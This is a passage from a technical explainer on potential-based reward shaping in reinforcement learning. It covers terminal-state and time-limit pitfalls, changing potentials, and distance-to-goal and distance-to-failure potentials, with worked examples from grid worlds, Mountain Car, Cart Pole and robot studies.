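In the peg example, restoring the discount factor made pushing better than holding still by 0.57, but the advantage is only 0.3 under the task reward alone. The extra 0.27 arises because the finished state still had a potential of 1. The run ends there, so no later step subtracts that potential, and γᵀΦ(last state) remains in the return. Because the agent's actions determine where the run ends, this term can change which policy is best.

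*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that nonzero potentials at terminal states can change the optimal policy. In its example, the agent can take either of two actions from a state, and each ends the run. The first gives no reward and leads to a terminal state with a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and leads to a terminal state with a potential of 10. Leaving out the starting state's potential, which is the same for both, the first action is worth 1,000γ with shaping and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the action with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

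The error can be dangerous when a terminal state is a failure. Suppose an agent stands at the edge of a gorge, with γ = 0.9. Reaching the goal on the other side takes 20 steps by a bridge and gives a reward of 1. Jumping ends the run after one step with no reward. A designer who ranks positions by straight-line distance might give the goal a potential of 1 and the bottom of the gorge 0.8. Leaving out the shared starting potential again, jumping is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Walking to the goal is worth 0.9¹⁹ + 0.9²⁰, or about 0.257, so the agent jumps. If both terminal states have a potential of zero, jumping is worth 0 and walking is worth about 0.135.

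Grześ's rule is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this rule is a later addition to the 1999 theorem, which in its basic form concerns runs that never end. In such a run, an agent that has jumped stays at the bottom of the gorge and receives a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 at every step. These terms add up to −0.72 when discounted to the start, which exactly cancels the gain from jumping. If a program stops the run at the bottom, the agent never receives these negative terms and keeps the gain. Setting the potential to zero there cancels the gain at once.

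Two simpler repairs do not work in general. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last step. The sum then stops one step earlier and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state, which can mislead the agent in the same way. The other repair gives all terminal states the same potential. Grześ shows that this is safe when γ = 1, because every run then ends with the same extra amount. With discounting, that amount is larger for runs that end sooner. In the gorge example, a shared potential above about 0.17 makes jumping the better choice.

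The drawback of the zero rule is that the agent gives back its accumulated potential on the step that completes the task. In the corridor, the last step earns −3. In tasks where the goal gives a reward of 1, Müller and Kudenko keep the potential between 0 and 0.9, so the agent always receives a positive total reward for entering the goal.

Negative potentials have a different drawback under the zero rule. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds has a line of lava with a single gap, and touching the lava ends the run. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5, so a step into the lava raises it to 0 and earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole run, an agent that dies and an agent that reaches the goal collect the same total from shaping, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has not yet learned what it loses by dying can judge a step only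 by its immediate reward. In their experiments, a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

Adding 1 to every non-terminal potential removes the bonus for dying and lowers the shaped return of every run that ends in a terminal state by exactly 1. The order of policies stays the same. However, the shaping term for the step into the goal is then close to −1, which weakens the signal that the agent has succeeded.

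### Runs that stop at a time limit

Training programs often stop a run after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent has not reached a terminal state. This is called truncation, and it can leave the last state's potential in the return. Suppose runs in the corridor stop after four steps, just enough to reach the goal from s1. With potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, finishing has a shaped return of −0.271. If the agent turns around in s4, the run stops in s3 with a return of 0.9⁴ × 3 − 1, or about 0.97. A program that only adds up the rewards would rate the second run higher.

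How to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, as in a two-minute game, the state should include the time left. Every state with no time left is then terminal and has a potential of zero. The same position keeps its usual potential when the agent reaches it earlier.

If the limit is only there to make training practical, the agent should account for the rewards that would have come after it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how ignoring these rewards biases value estimates, and lets runs continue past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are too small to matter. More commonly, a learning method adds its own estimate of the last state's value, as if the run had continued.

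The potential and this estimate have to match. Suppose the limit stops the agent as it steps from s2 to s3. State s3 has a potential of 3 and a shaped optimal value of 0.9 − 3 = −2.1. The potential and the estimate can be combined in four ways.

| Potential used for s3 | Value added after s3 | Estimate for the step right from s2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.1 | 0.7 − 1.89 = −1.19 | Correct if the task goes on |
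| 0 | 0 | −2 | Correct if the task ends there |
| 0 | −2.1 | −2 − 1.89 = −3.89 | Too low |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | Too high |

The third row shows an easy mistake, which is to set the potential to zero at every stop but still add the estimated value of the last state. The step right then seems worth −3.89, while the step left from s2 is worth −1.344, so the agent learns to turn back.

Some programs do neither and leave the remaining potential in the return. If the limit is long and γ is well below 1, this does little harm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stopped runs after 324 steps with γ = 0.99 and computed the potential at the limit as usual, so the remaining amount was at most about 4% of the largest potential.

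Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, derive how long the limit H must be to keep the best policy on top. For potentials between 0 and Φmax and rewards between 0 and Rmax, it is enough that

γᴴ × (Φmax + Rmax/(1 − γ)) < the gap in expected return between the best policy and the second best

The first term in the brackets covers the remaining potential, and the second covers the rewards that the limit cuts off. If both maximums are 1 and the gap is 0.1, a limit of 45 steps is enough for γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.99 requires 689. Preserving the order of all policies requires an even longer limit, because the condition must then hold for the smallest gap between any two of them.

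In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone and colleagues (2023) object to Grześ's rule for time limits because a potential of zero at the end gives all runs that miss the goal the same return. An agent that almost reached the goal then scores no better than one that never left the start. But both runs also earn nothing in the original task, so their equal scores follow from preserving the returns. How much this matters depends on the learning method. Q-learning still receives guidance from the shaping term at every step, whereas a method that compares only the returns of whole runs from the same start receives none.

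Cipollone and colleagues keep the usual potential at the end of a run and correct the resulting bias with a second learner. Canonaco and colleagues say this doubles the computation and argue that tasks with a goal do not need the correction. They prove that shaping keeps the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit, and in a navigation task with eight rooms their simpler method learned better than the one with two learners. Their proof does not cover policies that run out of time, such as that of the agent that turned around in s4.

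### Potentials without bounds

When a run never ends, the discounted potential has to approach zero over time. In the endless one-way corridor described earlier, the potentials grew too fast for discounting to do this, so the shaping term wrongly made walking away optimal.

That example also shows where the Bellman proof needs a bound. Q\* − Φ still solves the shaped Bellman equation there, but it gives walking away a value of 0 − 1 = −1, while the actual shaped return is 0. Without a bound, the equation has more than one solution, and Q\* − Φ may be the wrong one.

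A bound on the potential is sufficient but not necessary. If a robot's potential is the number of rooms it has searched, the potential has no upper limit but rises by at most 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted potential after 100 steps is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.003, and it continues to shrink. When γ = 1, nothing is discounted, so Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

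### Potentials that change during training

So far each state has had one fixed potential. In practice a designer may want to correct the ranking while the agent is learning, or a program may learn the ranking from new data. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping term is

F = γΦ(next state, t′) − Φ(current state, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in the current state, and t′ is the time when it arrives in the next one. On leaving a state, the agent gives back exactly the potential it received on arrival, even if the designer has since changed that state's potential, so the sum telescopes as before. The shaped Q\* is Q\* − Φ(s, t), which again lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Terminal states still need a potential of zero, and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds over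 time.

A program can easily get the shaping term wrong by looking up a state's potential again when the agent leaves. Suppose the agent arrives in s2 when the state's potential is 2, and the designer then raises it to 5. If the program subtracts 5 on departure, it subtracts 3 too much, because the agent was credited for a potential of 2. The program can avoid this error by storing the potential on arrival and subtracting the stored value on departure.

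An agent can settle on a policy even if its potential never settles, though some researchers had assumed otherwise before this proof. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave 100. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time they entered a state. For another group, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, so it tended to reward moving away from the goal. Although neither potential ever settled, both groups learned the 41-step route over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, but they took longer than agents without shaping.

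The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own, but does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In a small game, two agents could earn 10 by making matching choices, lose 10 by failing to match, or take a safe 5. Without shaping, they learned to earn 10 in fewer than 10% of cases. Random potentials raised that share, apparently because they changed how the agents explored. Grześ used a similar game to show that the terminal rule matters here too, because a large potential on the terminal state for mismatched choices turns those choices into a new equilibrium.

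Changing potentials need particular care when an agent learns repeatedly from a record of past steps, because the recorded rewards may come from an old potential. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating these rewards. If a program recalculates only the next state's potential, it mixes two versions and the shaping terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both states' potentials with the current version produces a valid shaping term, and Müller and Kudenko do this each time their learned potential changes. Every version of the potential then has the same optimal policies, but the values the agent is trying to estimate shift with each update. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not show whether a neural network can keep up with those shifts.

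## Distance to a goal as a potential

A designer who ranks states by their distance to a goal can use minus that distance as the potential, so that nearer states get higher potentials. In some tasks these potentials are also the optimal values. If every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the return of a run is minus its number of steps, so V\* is minus the expected number of steps the best policy takes to reach the goal. With this reward, the four cells of the corridor have optimal values of −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the goal has 0.

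Ng and colleagues suggested choosing a potential that approximates V\*. Shaping subtracts the potential from every optimal value, so if Φ = V\*, the shaped V\* is 0 in every state. In the corridor, a step right then earns −1 for the move and +1 for the change in potential, for a total of 0. A step left earns −2 and bumping into the wall at s1 earns −1, so the agent can recognise the correct action from a single reward.

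A designer who knew V\* would not need a learning agent, so in practice the distance to the goal serves as an estimate of V\*. If moves are deterministic and the only aim is to reach the goal quickly, ranking states by the number of steps remaining, d, fewest first, gives the same order as V\*. The values themselves depend on the reward. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and other moves give 0, V\* = γᵈ⁻¹. If every step gives −1 and γ = 0.9, V\* is about −6.5 at ten steps from the goal and −10 at a hundred. A potential of −d orders the states correctly in both cases but spaces their values incorrectly, which can affect how fast the agent learns.

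### Grids without walls

Ng and colleagues tested distance potentials on square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. At each step, the agent chooses north, south, east or west. It moves in that direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted.

They measured distance by the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal. From most cells, a random move is as likely to bring the agent closer as to take it further away. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 cells on average, which gives the estimate

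Φ₀ = −(Manhattan distance)/0.8

A cell eight moves from the goal has a potential of −10. The estimate is slightly too optimistic in the goal's row and column, where more of the random moves lead away from the goal and the average gain is only 0.75.

The experiments compared shaping with Φ₀, shaping with half of Φ₀, and no shaping. The table gives the average reward for one step from a typical cell, including the penalty of 1 for the step.

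| Potential | Trying to move towards the goal | Trying to move away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half of Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent learns nothing about direction from a single step. Half of Φ₀ underestimates every distance by half, but it still favours the right moves. Ng and colleagues noted that a potential can be useful even when it is far from V\*. Their experiments showed faster learning with shaping, but Laud and DeJong (2003) point out in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and colleagues did not analyse which potentials speed learning and which delay it.

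These grids were also an easy test for a distance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that they had no walls, so the Manhattan distance was always the length of the shortest path.

### A goal behind a wall

Suppose an agent stands beside the goal, with a wall in between. The shortest route goes four steps along the wall, one step around its end and four steps back on the other side. The Manhattan distance rises from 1 to 5 over the first four steps and then falls to 0 over the next five.

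With minus this distance as the potential, a base reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the first four steps each earn −2 even though they are correct, while bumping into the wall earns −1. The full route still has the best return, as policy invariance guarantees, but a new agent that judges actions by their immediate reward will prefer to stay at the wall. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes such a place as a local optimum, where an agent rewarded for being near the goal gets stuck. The paper uses distance directly as the reward rather than as a potential, but a misleading distance causes similar trouble early in learning in both cases.

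The shortest-path distance ranks the cells correctly. The agent at the wall has a distance of 9, and each correct step reduces it by 1. Computing this distance requires a map of the obstacles, while straight-line and Manhattan distances require only the positions of the agent and the goal. With a map, breadth-first search can find the distance from every cell in one sweep. It assigns 0 to the goal, 1 to the goal's neighbours, 2 to their remaining neighbours, and so on.

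*Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation* (2022), which studies robots that search for objects indoors, calls knowing the shortest distance a strong assumption that may not hold outside certain simulators. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) needs no map because it trains a program to estimate the smallest number of actions between two states. It then uses the negative of the estimated distance to the goal as the potential.

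If a designer has a full map and moves are deterministic, the agent could follow the falling distances to the goal without learning anything. Learning is still worthwhile if the map is available only during training. This was the case for Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents, which saw only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. A line of wall or lava crossed each 9 × 9 grid, and the position of its single gap changed from run to run. For each combination of task, view and potential, Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten agents for three million steps each. The table shows the average success rate over all of training.

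| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly sped up learning with both views, while the straight-line potential made no clear difference. The unshaped agents mainly struggled to find the gap. After early training they seldom died, but many of their runs timed out, and in 88% of those the agent never crossed the lava line. A straight-line distance can lead an agent past the gap. For example, if the lava fills column 4 except for a gap in row 2, an agent at column 3, row 7 is four cells from a goal at column 7, row 7, but its shortest path takes 14 moves. With the larger view, 23% of runs under the straight-line potential timed out before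 crossing the line, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential.

Unshaped agents already learned the wall task well, so shaping had little to improve. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning, and three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. They moved in loops until time ran out. When the potentials were raised by 1, two of ten agents still failed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not identify the cause. They suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to learn the shaped values, which depend on its position on the full map, but they did not test this. A correct ranking of the cells was therefore not enough to make learning reliable.

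In a 2026 study of fast drone flight by Zhang and colleagues, a drone flying at nine metres per second succeeded in none of its flights when its reward used straight-line distance and in 43.75% when it used shortest-path distance. This was a plain reward for progress, however, so the result does not show how the two distances would compare as potentials.

### Tasks that begin by moving away

Even exact distances do not help if the designer measures them to the wrong place. In another experiment by Ng and colleagues, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. When the next flag is further from the goal than the agent is, moving towards the flag takes the agent away from the goal, so a potential based on distance to the goal penalises the correct move.

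Ng and colleagues instead based the potential on the number of subgoals reached. The state must then record which flags the agent has collected, since the same cell is further along with three flags than with none. With n subgoals reached, the potential was

Φ₀ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here t is the estimated number of steps from the start to the goal, and the five subgoals are the four flags and the goal itself. The formula treats the five stages as equally long and the agent as halfway through its current stage. If the whole task takes about 40 steps, the potential is −36 at the start, −28 after the first flag, and −20, −12 and −4 after the second, third and fourth. Collecting a flag raises the potential by 8, and steps between flags leave it unchanged. A more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁, was also tested in the same task.

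In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) used similar counts in grid worlds with keys and doors. One potential was minus the number of moves to the nearest goal, ignoring obstacles. Others were the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up at least once. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the effect of shaping in these experiments depended on the structure of the task. Laidlaw and colleagues analysed only the tasks that their learning methods solved both with and without shaping, so their comparison leaves out any task that shaping made solvable or unsolvable.

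### The reward horizon

A potential that counts flags gives no guidance until the agent reaches the next flag. Laud and DeJong measure this delay with the reward horizon, the number of steps a learner must look ahead to tell good actions from bad ones by their rewards. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the best policy visits, the plan that collects the most reward over the next H steps begins with an action that is optimal for the whole task. The definition also limits how noisy the returns may be relative to the gap between the best plan and the others, so that a learner can identify the best plan in a reasonable number of trials.

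Because the shaping terms telescope, over H steps they add γᴴΦ(last state) to a plan's ordinary rewards and subtract a starting potential that is the same for every plan. Shaping changes the horizon because the last state's potential takes the place of all later rewards. If Φ = V\*, it replaces them exactly, so looking one step ahead is enough. In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) calls the resulting shaping term the "opportunity value" of an action and proves that it always reduces the horizon to 1.

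For the agent behind the wall, the shortest-path potential gives a horizon of 1. Without shaping, the agent must compare plans of ten steps, because every step carries the same penalty until a plan reaches the goal and the penalties stop. With the Manhattan potential it must compare plans of nine steps, only one fewer. Comparing plans of seven steps or fewer misleads the agent, because the Manhattan potential then favours bumping into the wall.

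Shaping can even lengthen the horizon an agent needs. In the original corridor with potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent in s4 earns −3 for entering the goal and −1.3 for turning back. It has to look 14 steps ahead before entering the goal appears better, whereas without shaping one step is enough. The potentials put the cells in the correct order but are too large relative to the reward at the goal.

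A long horizon slows learning because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and deterministic moves, there are 4 one-step plans and more than a million ten-step plans. Laud and DeJong describe a simple algorithm that tries every H-step plan from a state until it can pick the best first action with confidence. It then marks the state as known, takes that action whenever it returns there, and explores the states that follow. They prove that its learning time grows exponentially with the horizon and depends on the number of states that good policies are likely to visit, not on the total number of states.

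Laud and DeJong also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, which had to cover as much ground as possible in about 30 actions. They delayed a shaping reward that had worked well before. One version gave it after every action, while others gave its average once every five or fifteen actions.

| Shaping reward | Training runs until the walker first averaged 11 metres |
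|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The walker learned faster with earlier feedback, but the delayed versions also gave less shaping reward in total, because the walker received the average for each interval instead of the sum. The shaping reward also did not come from a potential, so this experiment is not direct evidence of how a ranking of states would perform.

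Laud's thesis tests a real potential on a 100 × 100 version of the grid used by Ng and colleagues. Laud divided the cells into bands by their Manhattan distance from the start. All cells in a band had nearly the same potential, and the agent received accurate guidance only on crossing into the next band, so the width of the bands set the reward horizon. As Laud widened the bands from one step to ten, each extra step slowed learning. At the maximum width of 198 steps, the agent learned about as slowly as without shaping. The trend was uneven for widths between about 100 and 150, where the walls of the grid limit how many more cells a wider band can include. A correct ranking with many ties can therefore be of little help if the agent has to take many steps to get from one rank to the next.

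### A partly wrong ranking in Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard test in which a car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the mountain on the right. The car has to swing back and forth to build enough momentum, so it must sometimes drive away from the goal. Distance to the goal is therefore a poor guide. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) instead ranks the states by the car's speed in either direction.

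This ranking orders some pairs of states correctly and others incorrectly. On the valley floor, a faster car can climb higher. But a car standing still high on the left slope ranks below one rolling slowly along the floor, although the car on the slope is about to pick up much more speed. The car has to slow down before every change of direction, so the shaping term penalises part of every successful run.

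Müller and Kudenko gave a reward of −1 per step and stopped each training run after 200 steps. The agent used a neural network to estimate Q\*. They compared an unshaped agent with several shaped agents whose potentials differed by a constant, which changed the reward for every ordinary step by an amount b. They averaged each result over ten training runs. Only the agents with b = 0 and b = 1 learned to solve the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the −1 reward for each step, gave the best policies. All the shaped agents ranked the states by speed, so the failures of the others among them came from the added constant, not the ranking.

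## Distance to failure as a potential

Some tasks have no goal to approach. A robot on a raised platform or a drone hovering among trees mainly has to avoid failing. Crossing the failure boundary, such as the edge of the platform, ends the run. A state's safety margin is its distance to that boundary, and a designer can rank states by this margin, with the largest at the top.

### The margin as a potential

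The simplest choice is Φ = margin. It is zero at the boundary, so a crash automatically satisfies the rule that terminal states have zero potential. Other terminal states, such as a charging dock two metres from the edge, still need their potential set to zero. If a fast robot is past the edge at the end of a time step, the program should record its margin as zero, not negative.

Suppose the robot moves one metre at a time and γ = 0.9.

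| Move | Margin before and after | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the edge | 3 → 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |
| Away from the edge | 2 → 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| Waiting far from the edge | 3 → 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 |
| Waiting near the edge | 1 → 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Over the edge | 1 → 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

The agent loses reward as it approaches the edge and gains reward as it retreats. Waiting reduces its reward by (1 − γ)Φ, a small penalty that is largest in the safest state. At a margin of 20, this penalty even exceeds the gain from stepping back one metre.

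The potentials of intermediate states cancel over a whole run, so the margin potential does not make falling any worse. A robot that starts with a margin of 3 receives a total discounted shaping reward of −3 whether it walks straight off the platform or waits forever.

### Potentials that plunge near the boundary

Losing one metre of margin matters more at a margin of 1 metre than at 20 metres, so a designer may prefer Φ = −1/margin, which falls more steeply towards the boundary. This potential ranks the states in the same order as the margin, but it is negative everywhere and has no lower bound.

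With this potential, a robot that crashes from a margin of 0.2 earns 0 − (−5) = +5 in a single step. But it first received 0.9 × (−5) + 1 = −3.5 for moving from a margin of 1 to 0.2, so the discounted total for the two steps is −3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 1. Waiting at a margin of 1 earns 0.1 per step, which also has a discounted total of 1 over an endless run.

An untrained agent has not yet learned the second half of this comparison, the value of waiting safely after a retreat. From a margin of 0.2, retreating to a margin of 1 earns 0.9 × (−1) + 5 = 4.1, while crashing earns 5. The difference of 0.9 is the discounted value of waiting safely, and until the agent learns it from experience, it will rate crashing higher. Using the plain margin as the potential ranks the two moves correctly from the start, because crashing from 0.2 earns −0.2 and retreating earns 0.7.

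Adding a constant cannot make −1/margin positive everywhere, because the potential drops below any fixed number close enough to the boundary. It helps to add a small number ε to the margin first. The potential

Φ = 1/ε − 1/(margin + ε)

is zero at the boundary, never exceeds 1/ε and is still steepest near the edge. With ε = 0.2, crashing from a margin of 0.2 earns −2.5 and retreating to 1 earns 1.25.

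Designers who use such curves directly as penalties also have to keep them finite. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) penalises a robot arm that comes too close to an obstacle in proportion to 1/(distance + ε), where ε keeps the penalty finite. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) uses a logarithm, which would become infinite at the limit, so it switches to a quadratic curve close to the limit and beyond.

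Negative potentials gave the same kind of bonus in the lava grids of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, where 53.3% of early training runs under the straight-line potential ended in lava. They also tried lowering the potential of every cell next to lava by about 0.12 to account for the danger. The share of deaths was then 56.3%, and the agents learned no faster. The deduction discouraged stepping next to lava, but it added the same amount to the bonus for stepping into it. It also applied to the gap in the lava line, which was the only way through.

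Müller and Kudenko tested a distance to failure in Cart Pole, a standard task where an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step, for up to 500 steps, and the run ends early if the pole tilts too far or the cart leaves its stretch of track. The potential ranked states by how upright the pole was and ignored the cart's position, so it covered only one of the two ways to fail. As in their Mountain Car experiment, they compared potentials that differed by a constant, which changed the reward for each ordinary step by b. Over ten training runs per setting, agents with b at or below zero learned faster and reached better policies than unshaped agents. With b above zero, the trained agents dropped the pole almost at once.

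The bonus for failing probably explains this difference. Müller and Kudenko added b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential, which adds b to the reward for each ordinary step. With γ = 0.99, a b of 1 lowers the potentials by 100. Dropping the pole then earns up to about 100 in one step, while keeping it steady earns about 2. A negative b raises the potentials and penalizes dropping the pole. All these agents used the same ranking of states.

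### Distance and braking distance

Raw distance can rank states wrongly when the agent cannot stop immediately. For example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² has a stopping distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice that rate.

| Distance to the wall | Speed | Stopping distance | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | −10 m |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 7.5 m |

Raw distance ranks the first car higher, but that car will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if it brakes immediately. The second car can still stop with room to spare. A better ranking uses the spare distance, which is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, or zero if the car can no longer stop. This requires the state to include the car's speed, just as the bicycle's state has to include its lean.

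Spare distance also gives the agent a clearer signal when it must brake to avoid the wall. Suppose a car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with one decision per second and γ = 0.9. If it brakes for a second, it slows to 15 m/s and is 32.5 m from the wall, still with 10 m to spare. If it does not brake, it is 30 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time.

| Potential | Shaping term for braking | Shaping term for not braking | Difference |
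|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | −20.75 | −23 | 2.25 |
| Spare distance | −1 | −10 | 9 |

Both potentials favour braking here, but spare distance concentrates the loss in the second when the car passes the point of no return. Raw distance mostly penalises the car for moving forward, which it does whether or not it brakes.

### States from which failure is avoidable

A car that can no longer stop in time has not failed yet, but it will. Such states lie outside what control theorists call the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that telling a controller to avoid failure at the next step is not enough, because the system may already have left the kernel, and then no action can prevent failure.

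The crudest ranking based on the kernel has two levels, with every state inside the kernel ranked above every state outside. It gives the agent a signal only when the agent enters or leaves the kernel. A finer ranking uses a quantity from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Each policy has a closest distance to failure, and a state's value is the largest such distance that any policy can achieve from that state. For the second car in the table, the best policy is to brake immediately, which gives a closest distance of 7.5 m. Spare distance is therefore the Hamilton–Jacobi value of this simple task, worked out by hand.

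This value depends on the single worst moment of a run, whereas a return adds up rewards over time, so an ordinary learning method must be changed to produce it. Massiani and colleagues describe another way to find the kernel, using an ordinary return. If every reward is zero except for a penalty on failure, the optimal value is zero inside the kernel and negative outside. Among doomed states, the value is higher where the agent can delay failure longer, because discounting shrinks a later penalty more. This ranking complements the spare distance, which orders the states inside the kernel and treats all doomed states alike.

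Massiani and colleagues computed the kernel for a simplified satellite with a weak thruster. The satellite fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. Its state has only two numbers, distance and radial speed, so they could calculate the value at every point of a 401-by-301 grid. Finding the kernel of a more complex system usually requires a detailed model or a lot of computation. A designer without either can still base a potential on a rough formula such as the stopping distance.

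When outcomes are uncertain, the definition must specify a probability of avoiding failure. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel as the set of states from which some policy avoids failure with probability 1. This can be too strict to be useful. If a strong enough gust can bring down a drone anywhere, no state belongs to the kernel, and the two-level ranking puts every state on the same level. In such cases, Massiani and colleagues suggest limiting the risk of failure instead.

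### Caution has to come from the reward

Even an accurate safety ranking cannot make a fully trained agent more cautious than the original reward does. Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 by two routes, with γ = 0.9. A shortcut along the edge takes five steps, but one time in ten the robot falls off on the third step. A detour takes ten steps and is safe. Falling has no penalty of its own.

The shortcut has a value of 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.59, and the detour has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If the starting margin is 3, a margin potential lowers these values to −2.41 and −2.61. The shortcut is still better by 0.20. Multiplying the potential by a thousand, or replacing the margin with an exact Hamilton–Jacobi value, would not change that gap.

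This is the same policy invariance that keeps a bad ranking from changing the optimal policy. If the designer thinks the robot should take the detour, the reward is wrong and the designer has to change it. The potential can still affect how often the robot falls while learning.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a simulated humanoid robot trained to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward included a penalty of 100 for ending an episode by toppling or colliding with itself. Two groups of agents also received scores for keeping the torso upright, the body 0.60 m above the ground and the legs symmetrical. One group received these scores directly at every step, and the other received them as potentials. A third group received only the basic reward. Each group had ten training runs.

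The average body height was 0.596 m with direct scores, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 m when the same scores were used as potentials. The direct reward made the target height part of the task, while the potential left the agent freer to run at a height that suited the basic reward.

The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they made the results more consistent. The variance in the basic reward between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct scores and 2.025 with neither. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each score from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The agents with potentials performed similarly across this range, whereas heavily weighted direct scores made agents run worse. The score for an upright torso harmed running the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

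Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because including it made training unstable. Strictly speaking, this loses policy invariance. By the formula for plain differences, the agent still receives each score as a direct reward, multiplied by 1 − γ. Their discount factor was 0.99, so this reward has one hundredth of the potential's weight, which may be why the robot's height stayed so far from the target.

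### Penalties for failing

The most direct way to make an agent more cautious is to subtract a penalty p when it fails. In the two-route example, the robot falls on the third step of the shortcut with probability 0.1, so the penalty lowers the shortcut's value by 0.1 × 0.9² × p = 0.081p. The detour becomes better once p exceeds about 2.5.

Massiani and colleagues prove that, in deterministic tasks, some finite penalty is enough to keep an optimal agent inside the viability kernel, provided that doomed states lead to failure within a fixed time. Any larger penalty also works and does not change which of the safe policies is best. This result gives a firmer basis to penalties that designers had often treated as a rule of thumb. However, it concerns optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues note that a very large penalty can hamper exploration in practice.

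The required penalty depends on how long an agent can delay failure after it becomes unavoidable. If failure comes T steps after the fatal mistake, discounting multiplies the penalty by γᵀ, so the designer has to make it 1/γᵀ times as large. With γ = 0.9, the penalty must be about three times as large for a delay of ten steps and nearly 200 times as large for 50. It therefore helps to penalise the earliest sign that failure is certain, such as a car's spare distance reaching zero, rather than the collision itself.

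Rewards that ignore part of the state also raise the required penalty. In the satellite task, Massiani and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 only when the satellite was at rest at its target distance, and any penalty above zero was enough. They then gave the same reward whenever the satellite was near that distance, whatever its speed. A satellite that passed through this zone too fast to stop still collected reward on its way to failure, so the required penalty rose to 111. Ranking cars by raw distance makes the same mistake, but here the mistake affects the optimal policy. Using the zone as a potential instead would have left the optimal policies and the penalty needed to make them safe unchanged.

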